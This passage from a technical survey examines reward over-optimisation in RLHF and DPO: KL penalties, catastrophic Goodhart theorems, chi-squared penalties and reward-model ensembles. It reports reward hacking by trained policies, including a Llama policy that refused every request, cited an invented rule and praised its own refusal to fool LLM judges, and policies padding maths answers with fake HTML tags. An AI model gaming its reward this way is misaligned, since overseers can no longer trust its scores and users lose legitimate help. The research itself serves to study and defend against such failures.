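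Two policies with the same divergence and average gold reward but different proxy rewards must still produce different responses. These could differ in variety, factual accuracy or anything else that barely affects gold reward. The equivalence with early stopping also can't hold for every proxy, because as a proxy gets closer to the gold model, higher proxy reward per nat must eventually mean higher gold reward per nat. One possible explanation for the 2022 result is that penalised runs need many more steps to reach a given divergence, and the extra steps go into exploiting the proxy's errors, which a better proxy would have fewer of.

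Gao and colleagues warn that the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters", and they mostly used PPO's default settings. They also could not explain why PPO's built-in limit on each update, which slows the growth of the divergence, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit penalty did.

### Five values of β against a language-model judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the KL penalty on newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Instead of a conventional reward model, they used a language-model judge that scores each response from 0 to 9. They fine-tuned their judges on scores from a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which also supplied the gold reward. The judge in the penalty test was built on Qwen3-14B and gave its score without reasoning first. Its scores agreed closely with the gold judge's on a fixed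 test set, at 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B against this judge with GRPO and set β to 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. The gold judge's scores showed similar reward hacking at every value. They call this consistent with the 2022 finding, but the penalty did worse here, since even the largest β did not prevent the hacking, whereas a strong penalty in 2022 at least made the gold reward settle early.

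How β affected the training judge's scores is unclear. Liu and colleagues write that policies could earn high scores from the judge when β was "larger than 0.01". Read literally, this means a heavy penalty coincided with high proxy reward, the opposite of what one would expect, so "larger" may be a mistake for "smaller". If so, β = 0.05 and β = 0.1 limited the proxy reward without protecting the gold reward.

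GRPO's reward scaling may be part of the explanation. GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each response's score, then divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, σ. With β fixed, the effective coefficient on the original scale is therefore β × σ. At β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 points per nat when σ is one point, but only 0.005 when σ is 0.05 points. As a policy approaches the top score of 9, its scores bunch together, so the penalty weakens when the policy is exploiting the judge most. This follows from the formula, but the sweep did not test it.

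### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) builds the KL term into its loss and trains the policy straight from the comparisons. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a penalty. Solved for the reward, that formula becomes

r(y) = β log[π*(y) / π_ref(y)] + β log Z

In the difference between two responses to the same prompt, the term with Z cancels. Putting this difference into the Bradley–Terry model gives a loss for each comparison that contains only the policy and the reference model:

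loss = log(1 + exp(−m)), where m = β log[π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − β log[π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

The policy is then its own reward model, with β times the log-ratio as the implicit reward. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, keep m but change the loss to (m − 1)² and max(0, 1 − m), respectively.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found over-optimisation even though no policy here is searching for high scores from a separate model. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, using all three losses and seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset, and the models' win rate served as the gold reward. As β fell and the policies moved further from the reference model, the win rate first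 rose and then dropped. Policies with a loose constraint often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse. DPO and SLiC gave similar trends with Gemma2-2b on comparisons of assistant replies.

The 2022 curve for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so the 2022 curve's fit is weak evidence that DPO and PPO fail in the same way.

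Model size mattered much more than policy size had in the 2022 experiments. At the same β, the 1-billion-parameter model drifted much further from the reference than the 6.9-billion-parameter model and began to over-optimise almost at once. The larger model was less prone to over-optimisation, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This is compatible with the 2022 results, because in DPO a larger policy is also a larger reward model, and Gao and colleagues had found that larger reward models are harder to over-optimise.

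A loss that contains the KL term can still fail to keep the policy close to the reference model, because it includes the log-ratio only for responses in the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, each with a reference probability of one third, and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and one preferring the second to the first. The loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely, whatever the probability of the third. A policy with probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.90 therefore has the same loss as the reference model, although its KL divergence from that model is 0.70 nats. Rafailov and colleagues observed this effect in a toy problem with a single comparison. At β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, all three methods moved substantial probability onto sequences that were not in the data.

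DPO is therefore a weaker test of the KL penalty than it appears from its formula. PPO measures the divergence on responses sampled from the policy, so it would penalise a drift towards the third answer. DPO's β controls how far training pushes the compared responses apart, and affects the total divergence only indirectly.

### Where a penalty has helped

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* provides the best recent evidence for a penalty on language models. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models on chat prompts against a learned reward model, and on school maths problems against either a language-model judge or a rule-based check. They also tried gradient regularisation, which replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the reward's gradient. This favours policies whose reward changes little when their weights change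 slightly.

| Task and model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat, win rate, 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% | 18.5% |
| Chat, win rate, 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
| Chat, win rate, 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Maths with judge, accuracy, 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Maths with judge, accuracy, 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
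| Maths with rules, accuracy, 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Maths with rules, accuracy, 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The chat results contradict a simple equivalence between the KL penalty and early stopping. The researchers stopped every chat run early, based on its win rate during training, and the penalised policies still came out 4 to 9 percentage points ahead, which suggests that they reach a higher peak. The comparison somewhat favours the penalty, because the researchers searched for the best β at each model size and an unpenalised run has no β to tune. They also didn't match the policies by divergence, so the results don't show whether the penalty moved the frontier.

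The collapse to 1.9% in maths supports a narrower claim, though it looks more dramatic. It was measured at the end of training, in a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained against a judge of the same size that could see the correct answer. In the similar run with the smaller policy and no penalty, accuracy peaked early and then fell, while the policy filled its answers with brackets and made-up HTML tags that fooled the judge. Penalised runs avoided the worst of this. Comparing endpoints in this way gives strong evidence that the penalty delays over-optimisation, but little evidence about its effect on peak accuracy.

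With rule-based rewards, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by almost eight points and made little difference to the larger one. This is consistent with many developers dropping the penalty when a program can check the answers.

Reference resets can outperform a fixed β, which is more direct evidence that divergence alone does not determine the gold reward. On Reddit summaries, resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, but did not improve that of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which stayed at about 82%. The single curve reported in 2022 therefore describes one training set-up and is not a general law.

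Image generators provide the clearest claim that a penalty does more than stop a run early. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, applied GRPO to Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, which turns noise into a picture over a series of steps. They added a little randomness to each step, so that the policy's next image follows a bell curve around a predicted image. The reference model's bell curve has the same width, and the divergence at each step is then

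KL = (distance between the two predicted images)² / (2 × variance of the added noise)

The researchers could calculate the KL divergence exactly at each step, which avoids the estimator problems that affect language models. They tuned β to keep the divergence small and nearly constant. With the penalty, the policy reached the same high reward as without it and kept its image quality, but training took longer. They conclude that the penalty is "not empirically equivalent to early stopping".

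Two of their three tasks used fixed rules, such as whether a picture contained the right number of objects. Those rules don't measure beauty or sharpness, so the penalty was mostly protecting qualities outside the reward. The third task used PickScore, a reward model trained on human comparisons of images. Without a penalty, quality held up but variety collapsed. In the scores collected in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026), PickScore rose from 22.34 to 23.41 without the penalty and to 23.31 with it, so the penalised policy kept about 90% of the gain. The penalised policy scored lower on aesthetics (5.92 against 6.15) and slightly higher on ImageReward (1.28 against 1.24), neither of which training had optimised.

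A very light KL penalty can be enough to reduce over-optimisation. With β = 0.001 and several rewards at once, *Flow-DPPO* (2026) reports less early exploitation of the secondary rewards and a better final score on the main one. In a toy problem in *GARDO* (2025), however, a large β stopped the reward from rising at all. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) and *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which propose other remedies, both say that the penalty reduces over-optimisation but can hold back real improvement.

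Training length doesn't obviously explain why these results differ from the judge sweep, since the chat runs lasted 500 or 1,000 steps and Liu, Yu and colleagues trained their policies for up to 1,200. The reward scale is a more likely cause. The chat and maths experiments used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, so their penalty did not weaken relative to the reward as scores bunched together. This can't fully explain the difference, because *Flow-GRPO* does divide by it and still found a benefit. The way β was chosen may also matter. Liu, Liu and colleagues chose it by watching the divergence, and the chat experiments chose it by results. The judge sweep tried four fixed non-zero values, and a penalty that was too weak at 0.1 might have worked at 1.

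### Does the exploit go away?

Even with a well-chosen β, the KL penalty does not correct the reward model's errors. The objective still rewards the policy for a response that the proxy overrates, and only penalises it more for making that response likely. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" that limits the damage a proxy can do but "does not repair the proxy itself".

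The maths experiments suggest how much damage can remain despite a KL penalty. With the judge, the KL-penalised 1.5-billion-parameter policy reached 55.5%, about 17 points below the same model trained with rule-based rewards. Random mistakes by the judge could explain part of that gap. But gradient regularisation reached 67.8% with the same judge, so training could recover at least 12 of those points without a better judge.

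Length is an exploit that researchers can measure directly, and Rafailov and colleagues tried to correct for it by adding a term to the loss of their 2.8-billion-parameter model that discouraged long summaries. This changed the relation between divergence and win rate, but the win rate still rose and then fell as divergence increased, so length was evidently not the only feature that training had pushed too far. The correction may even have made the decline worse, and at low divergence the corrected model did worse than the ordinary one.

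They also measured how well a response's length predicted its implicit reward. Length was a stronger predictor in smaller models and, more surprisingly, in models with a smaller KL budget. They hypothesise that a policy with a small KL budget relies on the simplest features that distinguish preferred responses, such as length. If so, a tighter constraint can make a policy depend more on a crude exploit, even while it limits how far the policy moves from the reference model.

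A rising gold reward doesn't rule out an exploit. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained policies without a KL penalty against judges that reason before they score. The gold judge's ratings climbed slowly at first, then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps. The Llama policy had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule that forbade it, and add a note praising its own refusal, and it did this in all 100 outputs the researchers inspected. The strategy also fooled GPT-4.1, the judge on a public benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6% in creative writing. Researchers testing a KL penalty by gold reward alone would have counted this policy as a success.

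*GARDO* targets the reward model's errors more directly. For each image, it compares the proxy's rating with the average rating from several other reward models, and treats a much higher proxy rating as a sign that the proxy is wrong. In its experiments, applying the KL penalty only to the most suspicious images, about 10% of them, was enough to prevent reward hacking and left the policy free to improve on the rest. The method cannot catch errors that the other reward models share.

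## What theory says about KL penalties and the size of reward errors

The experiments disagree about how well a KL penalty protects the gold reward. One reason may be the size of the reward model's rarest errors, which decided the outcome in the three-answer example. To reason about such errors, write the proxy reward of a response as

U = V + X

where V is the response's true quality and X is the reward model's error. Training raises U. How much V rises with it depends on how X is distributed and how it is related to V.

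### Bell-shaped errors

Suppose that V and X are independent across the reference model's responses and that both follow a normal distribution. Among responses with proxy reward u, the average true quality is then

average V = mean of V + (u − mean of U) × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

where Var is the variance. Selecting for a high score therefore selects partly for quality and partly for error, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, half of any extra proxy reward is real. If the error has three times the variance of the quality, only a quarter is.

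The same division applies to a policy trained with a KL penalty. The best policy weights each response by exp(U/β), which is exp(V/β) × exp(X/β). With normal distributions, this raises the average V by Var(V)/β and the average X by Var(X)/β. If both variances are 1 and β is 1/3, quality and error each rise by 3, and the KL divergence from the original policy is 9 nats. A developer who trusted the proxy would expect a gain of 6 and get 3. This shortfall grows as β shrinks, but true quality never falls.

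Gao and colleagues, who give the formula, point out that it cannot explain the decline they measured. They attribute that decline mainly to the policy drifting away from familiar responses, but errors with a different distribution could also cause a decline.

### Catastrophic Goodhart

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that much worse can happen when the errors are heavy-tailed. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential function as t grows. For example, an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t² is heavy-tailed, while normally and exponentially distributed errors are light-tailed.

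Their Theorem 1 says that if a quantity is heavy-tailed, a change of distribution with almost no KL divergence can raise its mean by any amount. The proof takes all the outcomes above a high threshold t and raises their combined probability to c/t. Each of them is worth at least t, so the mean rises by about c or more. The cost in nats is roughly

(c/t) × log[(c/t) / old probability]

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as the threshold rises.

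If reward errors exceed t with probability 1/t², an error above 1,000 occurs once in a million responses. Making it occur once in 100 requires a KL divergence of 0.01 × log(10,000) + 0.99 × log(0.99), or about 0.08 nats. Errors above 1,000 average 2,000 under this distribution, so the mean proxy reward rises by about 20. The table compares this with a higher threshold and with an exponential tail.

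| Chance of an error above t | t | Frequency after the change | Cost, nats | Gain in mean proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/t² | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 20 |
| 1/t² | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0013 | 20 |
| exp(−t) | 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.9 | 10 |
| exp(−t) | 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10.0 | 10 |

With the 1/t² tail, exploiting the larger, rarer error incurs a KL penalty about 64 times smaller for the same gain. Raising β gives only limited protection. At β = 1,000, the changes in the first and second rows each gain 20 points of reward, but the penalty is 82 points for the first and only 1.3 for the second. With the exponential tail, exploiting larger errors doesn't reduce the penalty for a given gain.

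By Theorem 2, if the tails are light, a limit on the divergence also limits the gain, and the gain goes to zero as the divergence does. For the exponential tail in the table, no policy can gain more than about 0.46 points at a divergence of 0.08 nats, or about 12.6 points at 10 nats.

If the errors are heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, the two theorems together imply that a policy can have a tiny KL divergence, an enormous proxy reward, and true quality no better than the reference model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. Theorem 3 extends the result to language models. Generating text only appends tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished response, so a policy can adjust its token probabilities to raise the probability of every response above a score threshold by the same factor.

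By Theorem 4, if quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the best policy grows without limit as β approaches zero. Some of the divergence still increases error rather than quality, as in the normal case. Kwa and colleagues find a similar split, under slightly stronger conditions, when responses are selected only for scoring above a threshold, so the problem is not specific to the KL divergence. This kind of selection resembles best-of-n with a large n. Raising the threshold improves the responses if errors are light-tailed, but if errors are heavy-tailed, average quality eventually returns to that of an unselected response, because nearly all the highest scores are due to error.

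### Do real reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They measured the whole reward because they had no separate measure of its error, but a light-tailed reward is good evidence of a light-tailed error.

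A sample of 16,000 texts provides little evidence about errors that occur once in a million, so the researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would diverge from the Llama model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. This result doesn't resemble catastrophic Goodhart, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. Both reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so the tests don't show whether current ones behave the same way.

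Theorem 3 proves that a bad policy exists near the reference model, but not that training will find it. A response that occurs once in a million samples might never appear in a training run. A model with a limited response length also has only finitely many responses, so its reward has a maximum and, strictly speaking, can't be heavy-tailed. The theorem matters in practice only if that maximum is very large and the errors below it are distributed as in a heavy tail.

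The reassuring results assume that error is independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which it is not. Quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores exceptionally good and bad responses perfectly, but makes normally distributed errors with a variance of 4 on mediocre responses, those with quality between −1 and 1. Nearly all the very high scores then belong to mediocre responses with large positive errors, so average quality does not keep growing as selection becomes stricter. Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0, but a direct calculation gives 1, the top of the mediocre range. This happens even though the errors are light-tailed and average zero at each level of quality.

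They also favour this kind of dependence as the explanation for the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. The features that most inflate a reward model's score may make a response worse. They can't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would have found such errors in the open models.

### Bounding the reward

A developer can exclude heavy tails by limiting the reward of each response, so that a small KL divergence can no longer raise the mean reward without limit. If scores must lie between 0 and 10, Pinsker's inequality implies that the mean reward can change by at most 10 × √(KL/2). A divergence of 0.08 nats can then raise it by at most 2 points, and 0.0013 nats by at most about 0.25.

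The limit must apply to each response's reward, not to the average. Kwa and colleagues warn against maximising an objective that subtracts the KL penalty from a bounded function of the mean reward, such as an S-shaped curve that levels off at 1. With heavy-tailed errors, a policy can raise the mean enough to bring that function close to its maximum with almost no divergence from the reference model. After that, it can improve the objective only by reducing the divergence further, which removes any real improvement, so every near-optimal policy is about as good as the reference model.

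Clipping can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of stock trading, where true gains and losses are heavy-tailed. An agent with clipped rewards would be penalised equally for a large loss and a ruinous one.

A KL penalty can also fail when the reward is bounded. No score in the three-answer example exceeded 4, yet the rare bad answer C still received most of the probability at a low β. How well the penalty works therefore also depends on whether the reference model gives bad responses a low enough probability.

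### When the reference model is an imitation

Developers usually train the reference model to predict what people write. They may trust those people never to do certain things, but the model can only estimate from examples whether people would do them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that keeping a policy close to the reference model does not keep it close to what those people would do.

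Suppose a person never takes some harmful action and an imitation of that person takes it 1% of the time. The divergence of the person from the imitation is only 0.01 nats, so the imitation is excellent by the usual training measure. A policy that copies the imitation exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the person, because it sometimes takes the harmful action. The person and the policy can therefore both have a small divergence from the imitation even when the policy's divergence from the person is large.

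Their main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that weights every computable explanation of its data, with more weight on those with shorter programs. In an unprecedented situation, the data can't rule out that a person who has acted normally until now will start acting differently. The imitator must therefore give appreciable probability to any new behaviour with a short description, such as maximising a simply defined reward. This means a policy can wait for an unprecedented event and then switch to near-optimal reward-seeking, while adding only a modest, one-time number of nats to its KL divergence from the imitator.

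More training data barely helps. It makes the simplest event that has not yet happened more complicated to describe, which raises the penalty for the switch, but the penalty grows more slowly than any unbounded computable function. Real language models are not idealised imitators of this kind, so the theorem is at most a warning about a tendency.

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues had Mixtral, an open language model, play both the teacher and the student in a conversation. They trained the teacher to make the student's replies sound positive, as judged by a small sentiment classifier. The reference model was Mixtral before this training, and they built the policy so that its divergence from the reference over a whole 256-token conversation could not exceed a fixed budget. They used a budget because no constant β had worked. Once the policy found a rewarding strategy, the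 penalty was too weak to matter, and a stronger penalty prevented any learning.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The policy used much of its budget on the first few silences. Mixtral then assigned high probability to further silence, so each additional one used little of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher fell silent less reliably. GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat policy in 88.7% of comparisons and to the 10-nat policy in 84.7%.

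A divergence of 10 nats is enough for a model to always do something that the reference model would do in one of every 22,026 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that teachers in the training data stayed silent even that often when students said things like "I didn't want to bother you". Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, because more of each conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues recommend that developers monitor the total divergence of a conversation rather than the average per token.

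The experiment shows that a policy can push an imitation into a simple, unhuman pattern with little KL divergence. As the researchers acknowledge, it doesn't confirm that reward-seeking is such a pattern, because the pattern in the experiment, silence, was simple for other reasons. The sample was also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which they discarded because the policy had learned too little.

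The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability assigned to it by any explanation that is still plausible. The leftover probability is the chance that it asks a person for help. If the true explanation is among the plausible ones, the policy diverges from this imitator at least as much as it diverges from the person, so limiting its divergence from the imitator also limits its divergence from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator for a language model.

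### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a good proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on responses from the reference model, which a developer can reasonably expect of a reward model. It defines reward hacking as what happens when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference model.

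The three-answer example fits this definition well. The correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.92 under the reference model, where C is too rare to affect it much, and −0.92 under the best policy at β = 0.5, which outputs C about half the time.

From the correlation r, Laidlaw and colleagues derive a lower bound on the true improvement:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

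The formula measures both gains in standard deviations under the reference model. The chi-squared divergence χ² is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's responses, minus 1. It appears because a correlation limits the average squared error on the reference model's responses, and the ratio π/π_ref determines how much that error can grow under the policy. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it rises much less when a rare response becomes common.

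Applied to the three-answer example, with the results converted back into points of reward, the bound is close to the actual change:

| Best policy under a KL penalty | KL, nats | χ² | Change in true reward, lower bound | Change in true reward, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| β = 1 | 0.21 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| β = 0.5 | 3.02 | 255 | −0.96 | −0.93 |

When β falls from 1 to 0.5, the KL divergence grows about 14-fold and χ² about 180-fold, so a developer monitoring χ² would have had a much clearer warning.

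If the right-hand side is above zero, the true reward has improved, but the bound does not guarantee that training can achieve this. Calculating the bound requires r, so the developer needs some measure of true quality on the reference model's responses. The bound would be misleading if the correlation held on those responses by luck or because the judges share the reward model's mistakes.

### A chi-squared penalty

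The bound suggests penalising χ² instead of the KL divergence. For small changes, half of χ² is almost equal to the KL divergence, so the two penalties are easy to compare if the new one is λ × χ²/2, with λ in place of β. The best policy then becomes

π(y) = π_ref(y) × [1 + (r(y) − ν) / λ]

where r(y) is again the proxy reward, ν is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1, and any negative result counts as zero. The multiplier grows in proportion to the reward, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially.

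| Coefficient (β or λ) | True reward, KL penalty | True reward, chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | −0.64 | 0.70 |
| 0.1 | −2.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | −2.00 | 0.09 |

In the three-answer example, the chi-squared penalty allows a much better policy and works over a much wider range of coefficients. It still fails when the coefficient is too small. At λ = 0.01, the policy chooses C with a probability of 30%, and at smaller values it chooses C most of the time.

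Laidlaw and colleagues found a smaller advantage for the chi-squared penalty over the KL penalty when they trained language models with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. They ran five random seeds per setting and reported the median score at the best coefficient. The reference model scored 16.37, the policy with a KL penalty 16.81 and the policy with a chi-squared penalty 16.94. The difference of 0.13 between the penalties is less than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better. Training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16, a far larger effect than the choice of penalty.

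For agents that act over many steps, the choice of what to penalise can matter more than the penalty's formula. In a simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy in its individual actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalised differences in how often the two policies reached each combination of situation and action. With a chi-squared penalty on this measure, the true reward (in thousands) was −47.6, compared with −72.6 for the reference policy and −73.4 with a KL penalty on individual actions. A KL penalty on the new measure reached −48.9, so most of the gain came from changing the measure. For a chatbot that gives a single reply, the two measures are the same.

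### Guarantees for DPO

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, brought the chi-squared penalty to DPO. Wherever DPO's loss contains the logarithm of π/π_ref, their method, χPO, adds the ratio itself:

log(π/π_ref) becomes π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref)

This corresponds to penalising half the χ² divergence plus the KL divergence. If true rewards span a range R, the best policy can multiply a response's probability by at most about 1 + R/β, compared with exp(R/β) under the KL penalty alone. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and 22,026.

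The guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π, such as one that always gives a good, ordinary answer. With n preference comparisons, the trained policy's shortfall relative to π is at most proportional to √(C/n), where C is the average of π/π_ref under π. C is small if the data include plenty of responses like those π would give. DPO has no such guarantee, and its shortfall can depend on how well the data cover every policy the model could represent, including ones that rely on responses nobody has compared.

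Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a safe answer that the reference model gives half the time and two rare answers that it gives with probability 1/(2n) each. The safe answer is worth 0.5, one rare answer is worth 1, and the other rare answer and the remaining answer are worth 0. There is a fair chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, so the implicit reward may be higher for the worthless one. At β = 1/(2 log n), DPO then makes the worthless rare answer as likely as the safe one. A smaller β makes it more likely still, while a larger β leaves too much probability on the other worthless answer. With χPO and a well-chosen β, the shortfall against the safe answer shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

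The guarantee has demanding conditions. The compared responses must come from the reference model, people's choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, the network must be able to represent the best penalised policy, and its implicit rewards must have a limited range. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the true reward. To get the stated rate, the developer must choose β using C. C is normally unknown, in which case the shortfall is proportional to C/√n.

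Developers often violate the first condition because they train small models on responses from larger ones. UltraFeedback, a widely used set of comparisons, includes responses from GPT-4, whose probabilities outsiders cannot see. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) remove this condition in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. Their method, PEPO, divides the comparisons into separate parts and trains a DPO-style policy on each. When generating text, it puts the policies' probabilities on a common scale and scores each response by the lowest one. A response with a high probability under only some of the policies therefore stays unlikely, much as it would under the pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues.

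The shortfall of PEPO also depends on how well the data cover the one policy used for comparison, but the developer doesn't need to know that coverage. The proof treats every prompt and response as a separate item, so nothing learned about one carries over to another. The bound on the shortfall grows in proportion to the number of possible responses, so it is useless as a numerical guarantee for language models. Under the theorem's formula, PEPO would also need more than 7,000 policies for a single prompt and 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 32,000.

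Barla and colleagues needed only two or three policies in their experiments on UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate against the initial model rose for a few passes through the data and then dropped sharply, while PEPO's rose and levelled off. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, PEPO's win rate at its best point was 76.1%, and χPO's was 70.7%. With Mistral-7B, the figures were 87.2% and 82.8%. Adding more policies made the results worse for two of the models, because each policy had less data to learn from. These results are good evidence that agreement between separately trained models can limit over-optimisation, but the theorem doesn't explain why so few models were enough.

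## Combining the scores of several reward models

PEPO is conservative because it requires several policies to agree. Most work on ensembles instead combines reward models and trains a single policy against the combined score. This can help if the reward models have different errors. They are all trained on the same comparisons, so they mostly give similar scores to responses like those in the data. The comparisons don't determine the scores of unfamiliar responses, so chance differences between the models begin to affect those scores. One model may then greatly overrate a response to which the others give ordinary scores.

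The simplest way to produce such differences is to fine-tune one pretrained language model several times on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. The seed determines the starting weights of the output layer that returns the score and the order of the training data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) calls the result a finetune ensemble. In a pretrain ensemble, the members start from language models that were pretrained separately with different seeds. Fine-tuning five copies of an existing model takes far less compute than pretraining a larger one, although every response then needs five scores. Each member can also learn from all the comparisons, unlike the policies in PEPO.

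### Five aggregation rules

An aggregation rule is the formula that turns the members' scores r₁, …, r_k for a response into one reward. The common ones are

mean = (r₁ + … + r_k) / k

median = the middle score

minimum = the lowest score

mean less standard deviation = mean − σ

mean less variance penalty = mean − λσ²

where σ² is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets how much disagreement costs. Training with the minimum often goes by the name worst-case optimisation, and training with the variance penalty by the name uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

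Suppose five members score three new answers to a prompt. Answer A is decent, and the members score it 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. Answer B is poor, but the fifth member overrates it, and it gets 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 5.2. Answer C is better than both, but the fifth member underrates it, and it gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.5.

| Rule | A | B | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.70 |
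| Median | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2.00 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Mean less standard deviation | 0.94 | −0.80 | 1.10 |
| Mean less 0.5 × variance | 1.00 | −0.80 | 1.52 |

Only the mean ranks A and B in the wrong order. It divides the fifth member's five-point error by five, and the remaining one point is still enough to reverse the order. The variance penalty corrects the order at any λ above 0.05. When the third answer is included, however, the minimum puts A first, because a single low score determines the rank of the best answer.

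Rescaling the scores can change the ranking under the variance penalty but not under the standard-deviation penalty. Doubling every score doubles the mean and the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so under the variance penalty it has the same effect on the ranking as doubling λ. A value of λ that worked with that penalty for one set of reward models may therefore be far too large or too small for another.

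With the variance penalty, raising one member's score lowers the combined reward once that score is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean, which is one point at λ = 0.5. This is useful when the high score is an error, because the policy loses reward by exploiting that member further. But if the high score is deserved and the other members have missed something, the policy loses reward for a good answer.

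### Fixing the zero point

None of the rules except the mean works unless the members measure from the same zero. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on score differences between responses to the same prompt, so a member can add one constant to all its scores for one prompt and a different constant for the next:

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

The preference comparisons don't determine C(x), the constant added to a reward model's scores for prompt x. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the minimum or median of the ensemble members' scores is meaningless if the members have different constants.

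Suppose the fifth member's scores for the prompt above are all 10 points lower. It now scores A at −9.0 and B at −4.8, but its predicted probability that a labeller would choose B is unchanged. Under the minimum, B now beats A by −4.8 to −9.0, because the faulty member supplies the lowest score for both. B also wins under the variance penalty, by −2.8 to −9.0. The median still favours A because only one member has shifted. If all five had widely different constants, the member with the middle constant would decide every ranking alone.

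Shifting the fifth member lowers the mean by 2 for both answers, so B stays ahead by 0.2. The constants don't affect a KL-penalised policy trained on the mean either, since they multiply every term in the formula for π* by the same factor and cancel when the probabilities are rescaled. They do matter with the variance penalty, because they add their own variance and twice their covariance with the members' scores. The first term is the same for every response to a prompt, but the second changes from response to response, so arbitrary constants affect which response wins.

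Eisenstein and colleagues remove most of this freedom during training. They add a small penalty to each member's loss, proportional to

[r(x, preferred) + r(x, rejected)]²

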